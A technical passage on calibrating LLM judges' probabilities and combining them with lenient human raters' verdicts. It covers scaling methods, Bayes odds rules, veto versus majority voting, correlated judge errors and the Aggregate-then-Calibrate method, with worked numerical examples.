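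The second step is to fit a correction that turns scores into probabilities. In the table, s is the score, L = ln[s / (1 − s)] is its log odds, and σ converts log odds back into a probability.

| Method | Corrected probability | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(L / T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | σ(aL + b) | 2 |
| Beta calibration | σ(a ln s + b ln(1 − s) + c) | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase that never goes down as s rises | One per step |

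Temperature scaling can correct a model that is too confident in both directions, but it can't correct a lenient one. It leaves a score of 50% unchanged and never moves any other score across 50%, so every answer that the lenient model scores above 50% would stay above it.

Platt scaling can also shift all the scores downward. With a = 1.91 and b = −2.08, it turns 59% into 20% and 86% into 80%, the correct values in the running example. It is less accurate at other scores, turning 77% into 56% instead of 60% and giving a certainly wrong answer 11% instead of 0%. The analyst doesn't need the rater's error rates, but does need answers that someone has checked against the truth.

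Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve. It starts from the share of correct answers at each score and merges neighbouring scores wherever a higher score has a lower share. With few verified answers, many of the steps in the fitted curve will reflect chance.

### What a small label budget can buy

Fitting a correction takes far fewer verified answers than testing whether it works. If 70 of 100 answers given a 70% probability of being correct turn out to be correct, the 95% interval for the true share of correct answers runs from about 61% to 79%. Checking five levels of probability this precisely takes 500 verified answers.

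In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), LLM judges stated how likely another model's answers were to be correct in eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. The paper tested corrections fitted to just 16 answers. It measured the results with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one), so lower scores are better.

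For the eight small judges in the main experiment, temperature scaling lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243 and made it worse in only 9% of cases. A judge that answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so the scaled judges were only slightly better than that on average, and the correction mainly prevented the harm caused by overconfidence.

A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started at 0.232, and Platt scaling on 16 answers lowered this to 0.180. That is a real gain in information, but it comes from one model and 24 test answers per task. Afrin and Shihab also devised a formal test for whether a correction borrowed from another task has failed. The test needs 1,266 verified answers per task to keep its margin of error for each average within five points.

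Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that an organisation with several judges should keep them all and spend its labels on calibration rather than on finding the best judges. If a judge is right only 30% of the time on yes/no questions, reversing its verdicts makes them right 70% of the time. An extra judge can't make the best possible forecast worse if the analyst knows how reliable each judge is. By the same argument, a lenient rater's verdicts are worth keeping.

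Li tested this on four collections of paired answers, with panels of up to 174 judges choosing the better answer in each pair. After beta calibration, on all four collections, the full panel predicted the right choice better than the five most accurate judges, and about 30 labels seemed to be enough.

These results are suspiciously good. On one collection, a majority vote of the judges was right 70% of the time. Recalibrating only the share of votes raised this to 100% on pairs that Li had held out. Isotonic regression collapsed all the scores into one and still made almost perfect predictions. Both results would make sense if nearly every pair had the same correct label, for example because the better answer always came first in the data. The correction would then need only a few labels to learn which answer to choose, however good or bad the judges were.

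Without beta calibration, the five most accurate judges were right 79% of the time on the same collection, compared with 74% for the full panel. The theoretical case for keeping weak judges still holds, but the experiments don't show that 30 labels are enough to benefit from them.

### Groups and new material

A model can be calibrated over a whole set of answers but miscalibrated on every group in it. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance of being correct to each of 200 answers, 100 short and 100 long, and that 90 of the short answers and 50 of the long ones are correct. Overall, 140 of the 200 are correct, which is 70%, but the model underrates the short answers by 20 points and overrates the long ones by 20. If the rater is also too generous with long answers, the model's overestimates will reinforce her mistakes where they most need correcting.

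*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats several known biases of LLM judges as miscalibration within groups. For instance, a judge that favours its own family of models is overconfident about answers from that family. The remedy is multicalibration, which repeatedly finds groups where the average difference between prediction and outcome isn't zero and shifts the predictions for those groups.

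On five collections of paired answers, this reduced the worst calibration error by a median of 64% for groups based on the order of the answers, 60% for those based on length and 46% for those based on model family. It beat corrections fitted to the whole set in all 14 comparisons. But it needs a lot of data. The gains were largest on collections with tens of thousands of labelled pairs, while errors for order and model family stayed above 11% on the smallest collection, of 709 pairs. Most of the labels recorded human preferences, so a bias that people share with the judge would remain.

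New material causes similar problems. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on one task and applied it to another, it made the small judges' probabilities worse in 34% of cases, compared with 12% when they fitted it on 16 answers from the new task. Temperature scaling transferred better, making the probabilities worse in 13% of cases when fitted on another task and 9% when fitted on the new one. For four somewhat larger judges, whose original probabilities were better, Platt scaling fitted on another task made them worse more than half the time.

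They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new material without verified answers from it. Suppose all the new answers look identical, and either 25% or 75% of them are correct. Any method must give the same probability in both situations, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

### Whether current models are lenient

A general-purpose language model can be lenient even if nobody trained it on a particular rater's verdicts. In Rilke and Sliwka's study, GPT-5-mini's ratings of typing work were close to the statistical optimum when it had objective results to rate from. But they also gave it the names of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and told it to put the worst fifth in the lowest grade. It put 0.2% in that grade and 3.4% in the second-lowest. Since a fifth of the executives belong in each grade by definition,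 this shows leniency without any reference standard for individual executives.

The model then wrote job applications at five levels of quality, and a separate copy rated them. On a scale from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", the copy gave most of the worst applications a grade one or two steps too high. When it rated five applications at a time and was told that each grade should cover a fifth of them, its grades came close to that distribution. However, rating in groups made it more generous to the executives. The application test also depends on the model's idea of quality, because the same model wrote and rated the texts.

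Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn leniency from human writing about performance, which is rarely harsh, and default to it when they have no objective standard. This would explain why GPT-5-mini did well on the typing task, where it had such a standard.

Corsi and colleagues found a different pattern in university marking. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, and tested the results on 608 of them. At every university, each model's marks averaged 0.8 to 4.2 points out of 100 lower than the human markers'. But the models' combined marks were 11.6 points too high for work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for work in the top class. The leniency towards weak work would be a problem for a university that used the models to catch undeserved passes.

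How much of this compression is justified depends on what human mark goes with a given machine mark, which we can estimate roughly from the published correlations and spreads. Each extra machine mark corresponded to about 1.4 extra human marks at Cambridge, but only about 0.7 at Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. For a calibrated marker the figure would be 1, so the machine's marks needed to be further apart at Cambridge and closer together at the other two.

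This helps explain why a single correction didn't work. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points, but stretching them to match the spread of the human marks raised it to 7.6. Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks didn't make any of them more accurate, and their stated confidence was uninformative.

Using several models didn't solve the problem either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% that independent errors would produce. Their judgments agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate.

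This study used a single moderated human mark for each assignment as its reference standard. If the human markers were three points too generous, a model that seemed three points too severe would be right on average. The study therefore measures calibration to these universities' marking, which may be lenient.

Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports how two LLM judges assessed answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The two models had answered almost equally well.

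| Source of the answers | Truly correct | Mistral Large's estimate | Gemma 4 31B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 73.8% | 77.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 73.5% | 82.2% | 74.9% |

Mistral Large was lenient with both Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, but more than twice as lenient with Qwen 2.5. Gemma 4 31B was close to the truth for both and slightly severe with Gemma 3. A judge's leniency can therefore depend on which model's answers it is checking, even when the questions are the same.

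A more accurate or newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and honestly stating their chance of being right. Two models scored better than the human tester. These results measure models' confidence in their own answers, which may differ from their confidence when judging someone else's.

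Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that work with LLM judges relies on their confidence being calibrated without checking that it is, even though the usual measures of calibration need only a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each example.

### Checks before relying on the model

Before an organisation treats a model as the calibrated party, it should:

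- find out which labels the developers used to train and calibrate it, and whether those labels recorded the truth or someone's approval;
- give it a few dozen answers that are certainly wrong, and look for inherited leniency if many score 50% or more;
- verify a random sample of the organisation's own cases, separate from those used to fit any correction, and compare the share that are correct with the model's probabilities at several levels;
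- check that the model's Brier score beats that of always giving the base rate, which would be 0.24 in the running example;
- repeat the comparison where its raters are most lenient, such as on long answers, fluent answers or weak work;
- repeat it whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of material changes.

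## Combining a rater's verdict or score with the model's

An analyst who knows a rater's two acceptance rates and has a calibrated model can combine the two judgments by counting. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 answers a 70% chance of being correct. About 700 of them are correct, and the rater in the running example accepts 95% of those (665) and half of the 300 wrong ones (150). So 665 of the 815 answers she accepts are correct (82%), as are 35 of the 185 she rejects (19%).

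Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, give the general rule. For yes/no verdicts it is simplest in odds, the chance that an answer is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong:

combined odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio of the verdict

If a rater accepts a share H of correct answers and a share F of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is H / F for an acceptance and (1 − H) / (1 − F) for a rejection. For this rater, the ratios are 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 and 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives 4.43 (82%) if she accepts the answer and 0.23 (19%) if she rejects it.

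The rule follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(correct | verdict, model) ∝ P(verdict | correct, model) × P(correct | model)

The last factor is the model's probability, provided the model is calibrated, so Kerrigan and colleagues recalibrate the model first. The factor before it normally requires separate acceptance rates for every score the model can give. If the rater's mistakes are independent of the model's once the truth is known, her two overall acceptance rates are enough.

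Of the answers she accepts, 74% are correct. That figure reflects both her tick and the 60% base rate, which the model's probability also includes. Multiplying the odds from the two probabilities would therefore count the base rate twice and give 87% instead of 82%.

### What a lenient rater adds

If this rater accepts an answer that the model rates at 30%, the probability that it is right rises only to 45%. Her rejections change the probability much more. If an organisation passes every answer that is more likely right than wrong, an answer she accepts will pass when the model gives it more than about 34%, but one she rejects will pass only when the model gives it more than 91%. By the variance measure used earlier for models, her verdicts provide 0.066 of a possible 0.24, and 77% of that information comes from her rejections, which make up 23% of the verdicts.

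The table covers 2,000 answers and shows what happens when an analyst combines her verdicts with those of the model from the first section that gives half of the answers 90% and the other half 30%.

| Model's probability | Rater's verdict | Answers | Correct | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Accepts | 905 | 855 | 94% |
| 90% | Rejects | 95 | 45 | 47% |
| 30% | Accepts | 635 | 285 | 45% |
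| 30% | Rejects | 365 | 15 | 4% |

Only the first group passes. It contains 50 wrong answers, whereas the rater alone would have passed 400 wrong answers and the model alone 100. But the combination also rejects 345 correct answers, so it makes 395 mistakes in total, hardly fewer than the model's 400. Its main benefit is showing which answers are doubtful. For 1,270 answers, the combined probability of being right, or of being wrong, is at least 94%. For the other 730 it is close to 50%, so those are worth checking further.

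The rule substantially reduced mistakes when Kerrigan and colleagues tested it on two collections of images labelled by online workers. On the harder collection, people mislabelled 10.0% of images, the model 11.1% and the combination 6.6%. On the easier one, the error rates were 4.6%, 6.1% and 2.9%. When the researchers used the model's top choice without its probabilities, the combination no longer worked on the easier collection.

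They also report that ten images with known labels are enough to estimate what the rule needs. Ten were enough because they started by assuming that a person is right about as often as the model, whatever the true answer is. Ten would not be enough for a lenient rater, who is right far more often about good work than about bad. Ten answers from the running example would include about four wrong ones, too few to overturn the starting assumption.

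The weight of a rater's rejections depends mostly on how often she rejects correct answers, so measuring her leniency isn't enough either. Suppose an organisation slips 50 correct answers into her work and she rejects two of them. The 95% interval for her rate of rejecting correct answers runs from about 1% to 13%. If she accepts half of the wrong answers, one that the model rates at 70% and she rejects could have anywhere from a 5% to a 38% chance of being correct. Uncertainty about how often she accepts wrong answers matters less. If that rate could be anywhere from 37% to 63%, the same answer would have a 78% to 86% chance of being correct if she accepted it, and a 16% to 24% chance if she rejected it.

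### Raters who never reject good work

Some raters reject only what is plainly bad. If a rater accepts every correct answer, H is 1 and a rejection has a likelihood ratio of zero, so a rejected answer is certainly wrong, whatever the model's probability. An acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1 / F. It doubles the odds that the answer is correct if the rater accepts half of the wrong answers, but raises them by only a ninth if she accepts 90% of them.

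Machine-learning researchers know this situation as learning from positive and unlabelled data. In medical records, for example, patients with a confirmed diagnosis have the disease, while the rest are a mixture of healthy people and undiagnosed cases. With a lenient rater, the confirmed cases are the rejections and the mixture is everything she accepts. If she catches the same share of wrong answers of every kind, the earlier formula for recovering the share p of correct answers becomes

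p = 1 − r / (1 − F)

where r is the share of answers she rejects. So if she accepts half of all wrong answers and rejects 35% of the answers on some topic, 70% of the answers on that topic are wrong. The analyst has one rate to estimate instead of two.

Assuming that a rater never rejects good work is risky, because a rejection then has a likelihood ratio of zero, which no model probability below 100% can outweigh. Suppose she rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts half of the wrong ones. If the model rates an answer at 99% and she rejects it, the answer still has a 91% chance of being correct, but an analyst who assumes she never rejects correct answers would put it at zero. Unless her rejections come with proof, such as a program that fails a test, it is safer to assume that she rejects a small share of correct answers.

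### Knowing only that a rater is lenient

An organisation often knows that its raters are too generous but has not measured by how much. Even so, if a rater accepts correct answers at least as often as wrong ones, her acceptance can't lower the chance that an answer is correct, and her rejection can't raise it. If the model gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the rater accepts it, the chance is therefore between 30% and 100%.

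If she also accepts bad work more often than she rejects good work, a rejection must move the odds at least as far as an acceptance does. F then lies between 1 − H and H, so F(1 − F) is at least as large as H(1 − H), and the product of the two likelihood ratios,

H(1 − H) / [F(1 − F)]

can't exceed 1. When two equally lenient raters disagree and make their mistakes independently, the disagreement therefore counts against the answer. With the rates in the running example, one tick and one rejection take an answer from 70% down to 31%.

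The rater's own acceptance rate narrows the range much further. Let A be the share she accepts of the answers to which the model gives probability p. An accepted answer in this group has a pH / A chance of being correct, where H is now her true-acceptance rate within the group. H is at most 1, so this chance is at most p / A. In the running example she accepts 63.5% of the answers rated at 30%, so an accepted one has at most a 47% chance of being correct (the actual figure is 45%). We can therefore conclude that such an answer is probably wrong without knowing her false-acceptance rate, and the bound holds even if her mistakes overlap with the model's.

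The probability that an answer is correct is harder to bound when the rater rejects it. If the model rates a rejected answer at 70%, the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 70%. If the organisation is confident that the rater rejects no more than a tenth of the correct answers the model rates at 70%, the upper limit falls to 38%.

### Majority vote and veto

Taking the majority verdict of several raters does little to correct leniency. Suppose three raters each accept 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and make their mistakes independently. The majority accepts 99% of correct answers but still accepts 50% of wrong ones. If each rater accepted 60% of wrong answers, a majority of three would accept 65% and a majority of nine would accept 73%. Adding raters reduces the share of wrong answers accepted only if each rater is more likely to reject a wrong answer than to accept it.

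Requiring all three to agree works much better. It passes 12.5% of wrong answers, though it passes only 86% of correct ones. Multiplying the likelihood ratios shows when this strictness is justified.

| Raters who accept | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being correct if the model gives 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 6.86 | 94% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.36 | 46% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.019 | 4% |
| 0 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

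When three lenient raters vote two to one in favour of an answer, it is less likely to be correct than it was before they voted. One rejection should be enough to reject any answer that the model rates as less than 73% likely to be correct, but the majority can decide above that threshold. An organisation with a calibrated model can therefore use a veto for some cases and majority rule for others.

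Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tried both on LLM judges, which were very lenient. The judges checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had reviewed all the feedback from six of these models and marked about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the 14 judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid. The strictest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid.

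Because so little of the feedback is invalid, one judge's rejection is weak grounds for discarding a piece. Out of 1,000 pieces, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would reject 37 valid pieces and 19 invalid ones. Jain and colleagues found that the best veto rule rejected a piece when at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. This rule caught 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and kept 95.5% of valid feedback.

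They mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table gives the largest error of each method.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Regression, no human annotations | 15.8 |
| Regression, annotations for five models | 1.2 |

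The majority vote did badly at first because 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unusable. An item needed eight votes to count as valid, so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection. The veto counted only actual rejections, so missing votes affected it much less.

The veto can estimate the total accurately while missing most of the invalid feedback. At the rates above, it would wrongly reject about 42 of 925 valid pieces and wrongly accept about 52 of 75 invalid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel, so the estimated share of valid feedback is only one point too high, even though most of the rejected pieces are valid. If more of the feedback were invalid, the mistakes would cancel less closely. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of four using the same human annotations they measured the error against.

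The regression estimates each judge's two rates and each model's share of valid feedback together, using the same linear relation between a rater's acceptance rate and the share of good cases. Without annotations, it had no reference point for measuring the leniency that the judges shared, and it did worse than a majority vote. With annotations for one model, it matched the veto. The 1.2-point error with five annotated models looks better than it is, because it is an average of six single errors (only one model was left to test on each time), while the veto's 2.8 points is the worst of six.

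### Raters who make the same mistakes

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that raters err independently, which Jain and colleagues' judges clearly didn't. If each judge had independently missed 75% of the invalid feedback, all 14 would have missed about 2% of it. In fact, all 14 accepted 26% of it, and no voting rule can catch invalid feedback that every judge accepted. If the judges had erred independently at the same rates, the four-vote veto would also have worked far better, catching about 48% of invalid feedback while wrongly rejecting only 0.2% of valid feedback.

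Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured such overlap for nine language models from seven developers. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators served as the truth. Kohli's measure is the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. However many judges with the same correlation an organisation adds, the number can't exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

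When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing judges from different developers barely helped, since the average correlation was 0.39 across developers and 0.44 within one. Asking the judges to reason step by step made them slightly more alike. More complex ways of combining votes also helped little. Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a simple majority on the main collection, and no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

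Kohli estimates that human annotators are more independent, with ten of them equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This may be too favourable to people, because the study treated the majority of annotators' answer as the truth, so any leniency most of them shared would count as correct.

Counting effective votes instead of actual ones roughly allows for overlap. If three lenient raters overlapped as much as Kohli's judges, they would be worth 1.7 votes. Three ticks would then multiply the odds by 1.9 to the power of 1.7, or about 2.9, instead of 6.9, and an answer rated at 70% would rise to 87% instead of 94%. The formula for effective votes describes how much an average improves with more voters, so applying it to odds is only an approximation. If all three raters accept the same fluent mistakes, requiring all three to approve an answer will pass as many wrong answers as one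 rater would.

Some biases are easier to remove because an analyst can reverse their direction. LLM judges that compare two answers often favour whichever comes first. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders, so the bias raises a given answer's log odds in one order and lowers them in the other. Averaging the two results cancels the bias, and half the difference measures it, without any reference standard. The method also uses a separate table of error rates for each human rater, and returns the probabilities that each answer is better and that the two are tied. Leniency has no equivalent of swapping the order. Asking whether an answer is wrong instead of right might expose a habit of saying yes, but not a reluctance to fail people's work.

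### Combining scores

When raters give scores instead of verdicts, the natural way to combine them with a model is a weighted average. Suppose the rater's score equals the true value plus a constant offset b and random noise with variance s². The model's score has no offset, but misses the true value by a random error with variance t². If the analyst gives the human score a weight of w and the two errors are independent, the expected squared error is

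w²(s² + b²) + (1 − w)²t²

The offset counts as b² here, in the same way as extra noise. The weight that makes the error smallest is

w = t² / (t² + s² + b²)

Take an offset of 0.8 points, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a model whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Estimate | Weight on the human score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Human alone | 1 | 0.89 |
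| Best average, offset left in | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Human alone, offset removed | 1 | 0.25 |
| Best average, offset removed | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Subtracting the offset improves accuracy more than any choice of weights, since the corrected human score alone is more accurate than the best average of the uncorrected score and the model's. That average is also still 0.42 points too high, which would matter if an organisation used it to decide who passes. Hiring three more raters with the same offset would reduce the error only from 0.47 to 0.41.

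Satopää and colleagues also recommend removing bias from forecasts before combining them. If the model's scores have no offset, the analyst can estimate the rater's offset by averaging the difference between her scores and the model's. With 100 cases, the standard error would be 0.11 points, small enough to preserve almost all of the gain. But if the model's own scores are 0.4 points too high, the estimated offset will be 0.4 points too small and the combined scores will be 0.4 points too high.

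Subtracting the average offset still works reasonably well when the offset varies randomly from case to case. If the offset averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, subtracting 0.8 leaves an error of 0.25, compared with 0.20 if the offset were constant. The correction fails when the offset depends on the work being judged, as it does with a halo effect.

### Why averaging probabilities falls short

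Averaging the rater's probability with the model's gives a number that isn't calibrated, even though both inputs are. The rater's probability here is the share of answers with her verdict that are correct, which is 74% for those she accepts and 13% for those she rejects. When she accepts an answer that the model rates at 90%, the average is 82% but the true chance is 94%. When she rejects one that the model rates at 30%, the average is 22% but the true chance is 4%.

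More generally, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight. The average is too cautious because each forecast reflects only part of the evidence. When two separate pieces of evidence point the same way, the combined probability should often be more extreme than either forecast, but an average can't go beyond the more extreme of the two.

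The weighted average of scores avoids this problem because the human score there is a noisy reading of the true value, not a calibrated forecast. The analyst uses that reading to correct the model. If the analyst had already calibrated the rater's scores by pulling them towards the mean, averaging them with a calibrated model's scores would make the result too cautious in the same way.

According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, averaging overconfident forecasts may still produce forecasts that are better calibrated than the individual ones, because the caution it adds offsets their overconfidence. But the two effects won't necessarily be equal. Ranjan and Gneiting instead adjust the average using a curve fitted to known outcomes, which can push it back towards 0% or 100%. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that this curve is flexible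 enough to correct forecasts that are too cautious or too confident.

### Learning the weights from data

Logistic regression is a more direct alternative. It predicts the log odds that an answer is correct as

β₀ + β₁ ln(model's odds) + β₂v

where v is 1 if the rater accepts the answer and −1 if she rejects it. The analyst fits the three coefficients to answers that someone has checked. The rule of Kerrigan and colleagues is a special case. For the rater in the running example it sets β₁ to 1, β₂ to 1.47 and β₀ to −0.83, so that a tick adds 0.64 to the log odds and a rejection subtracts 2.30. The negative β₀ comes from her leniency, and would be zero for a rater who erred equally often in both directions.

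Fitting the coefficients lets them adapt when the rater and the model make the same mistakes. If her verdict adds no information to the model's judgment, β₂ will come out near zero. If the model is overconfident, β₁ will tend to be below 1.

Kerrigan and colleagues found that logistic regression sometimes made slightly fewer mistakes than their rule but needed far more labelled data. Their images fell into 10 or 16 categories, which required more than 100 coefficients. A yes/no verdict requires only three, so the difference in data needed should be much smaller. Evidence about the rater's mistaken rejections is still scarce. In the running example, only 3% of the answers are correct but rejected by the rater, so 300 checked answers would include about nine of them.

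In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) applied logistic regression to a task in which people were less accurate than the models. Neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 had to tell real abstracts from altered ones with different results. The regression used each judge's choice multiplied by its confidence. Adding a person improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. The regression also did better than an elaborate Bayesian model, and ran in seconds, while the Bayesian model would have taken an estimated 12 to 13 days.

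People helped because they and the models struggled with different abstracts, and because people's confidence was informative. But Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that were only slightly better than people, and they expect the benefit to shrink as models improve. Their formula also needs a change for lenient raters, because it uses the same coefficient for a person's confidence whether they tick or reject. Separate coefficients would let a confident rejection count for more.

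### When the rater and the model see the same things

If the rater and the model both judge an answer from its text alone, and the model already uses all the evidence in the text, the rater's verdict adds no information about whether the answer is correct. An answer that the model rates at 70% still has a 70% chance of being correct whether she accepts or rejects it. The Bayes rule would nevertheless move that chance to 82% if she accepts and 19% if she rejects, because it counts the evidence in the text once through the model and again through her.

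Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that this happens whenever a person's verdicts are informative and the model already gives the true probabilities for the information the two share. As the model improves, a person looking at the same material becomes more likely to add only evidence the model has already used. They also prove that the rule gives the correct probability for each combination of verdict and model probability if the distinctions that the person and the model draw are independent once the truth is known.

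Nalisnick and colleagues also prove that a bare verdict can leave out information that no way of combining it with the model's score will recover. Suppose the model rates 200 answers at 70%, but the rater knows that 100 of them have a 90% chance of being correct and the other 100 have a 50% chance, and she accepts answers in each group at those rates. She ticks 90 answers in the first group, of which 81 are correct, and 50 in the second, of which 25 are correct. Since 106 of her 140 ticks are right, even the best possible combination will give all of them 76%, because it can't distinguish a confident tick from a hesitant one. That is correct on average but too low for the first group and too high for the second. Collecting several independent verdicts on each answer would recover some of the missing information, and so would asking raters how sure they are, if their stated confidence is informative.

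In their experiments, calibration was a poor guide to how well the combination would work, because the person and the model shared information. On the harder image collection from Kerrigan and colleagues' study, they made the same model more or less confident and combined each version with human labels. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. This is consistent with Kerrigan and colleagues' finding that recalibrating an overconfident model helps. A slightly underconfident model may do better still, because its lower confidence offsets some of the double counting of shared information.

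They then tested the opposite situation on images of skin lesions, using other models to simulate people. The best-calibrated image model did give the best combination when the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. When the simulated person saw the same image as the model, the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination.

Leniency by itself didn't change this pattern. Nalisnick and colleagues made the simulated people biased by replacing 20% or 40% of their verdicts with one fixed diagnosis, much as a lenient rater approves some work whatever its quality. They also tried random errors. In 55 of 56 comparisons, the best-calibrated model gave the best combination when the person had separate information but not when the information overlapped. The data used to estimate the error rates had the same bias as the test data, so the experiment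 didn't test raters whose leniency changes over time.

Once an organisation has measured the rater's error rates on verified cases, it can check how much her information overlaps with the model's on other cases without knowing the correct answers. It converts her verdicts into calibrated probabilities, here 74% and 13%, and calculates their covariance with the model's probabilities. Satopää and colleagues show that if the model already has all of her information, the covariance equals the variance of her probabilities, which is 0.066. If her mistakes are independent of the model's, the covariance equals the product of the two variances divided by the variance of the truth. For the model that gives 90% or 30%, this is 0.066 × 0.09 / 0.24, or about 0.025. If the covariance is close to 0.066, her verdicts may add little to the model's information.

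## Taking the ranking from people and the scale from a model

A rater who adds ten points to every essay still puts the essays in the right order. If her leniency is this uniform, an organisation can keep her ranking and replace her scores with a model's. It doesn't need to estimate how lenient she is, as it would for the Rasch approach or the weighted average of scores.

A lenient rater's ranking is only useful if her ratings show it. When she gives half the essays the top mark, nobody can tell which of those essays she thinks is best. Asking raters which of two essays is better avoids this problem, since a comparison has no top mark.

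### How Aggregate-then-Calibrate works

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, describe a two-stage method of this kind, which they first presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The first stage combines many raters' comparisons into one order, using a model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. The probability that rater u prefers case i to case j is

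P(u prefers i to j) = F(γᵤ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the qualities of the two cases, γᵤ is the rater's precision and F is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference into a probability. Suppose one case is better than another by one unit and F is the logistic curve. A rater with a precision of 2 will prefer the better case 88% of the time, and a rater with a precision of 0.5 only 62% of the time.

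Uniform leniency has no effect here. If a rater adds b to her impression of every case, the difference between cases i and j is (sᵢ + b) − (sⱼ + b), which equals sᵢ − sⱼ. The same cancellation makes shared leniency impossible to detect in the Rasch model, but the cancellation does no harm when only the order matters.

An algorithm starts by giving every case the same quality and every rater the same precision, then repeatedly adjusts both to make the observed comparisons more probable. Sorting the cases by estimated quality gives the consensus order. Raters who often contradict the consensus get a low precision and count for less. That helps if they are careless, but not if they noticed a flaw that everyone else missed.

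The second stage, isotonic projection, changes the model's scores as little as possible to make them match the human order. Suppose people have ranked four essays from worst to best, and the model's scores in that order are 52, 60, 56 and 70. The second and third scores clash with the ranking, because people preferred the essay with 56 to the one with 60. The algorithm replaces both with their average, which gives 52, 58, 58 and 70. The squared changes add up to 2² + 2² = 8, the smallest total that removes the clash, whereas swapping the two scores would give a total of 32. If an average clashes with the next score, the algorithm pools that score too.

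Xie and colleagues call this step calibration, but they point out that they only mean making scores agree with an order.

The projection never changes the average score, which is 59.5 before and after in this example. Human leniency therefore can't raise the average, but the model's leniency remains. If the model scores every essay five points too high, every final score will also be five points too high. The method still needs a model that is right on average, which we can check only against a reference standard.

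If people and the model rank two essays in opposite orders, the essays get the same score. This is a reasonable compromise for an organisation that wants good scores, but it doesn't help one that has to choose between the two essays.

### Assumptions and experiments

The method assumes that all raters judge the same underlying quality and differ only in how precisely they judge it. It also assumes that their comparisons are independent, that the consensus differs from the truth only by random noise, and that this noise is unrelated to the model's errors.

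Xie and colleagues prove that if the consensus order is exactly right and the model's order isn't, the projection brings the scores closer to the truth. An exactly right order is unlikely with more than a few cases, so they also derive a limit on the error when the order is partly wrong. The model's bias adds 2‖ν‖² / n to that limit, where ν lists the bias on each of the n cases. They state that the bias matters less as the number of cases grows, but that holds only if the total bias, ‖ν‖², stays fixed. If every score is b points too high, ‖ν‖² is nb² and the term is 2b², however many cases there are.

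The method was tested on the difficulty of texts and the number of dots in images. The table shows results for the logistic version of the first stage. The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Test | Measure | People alone | Model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.375 | 0.399 | 0.403 |
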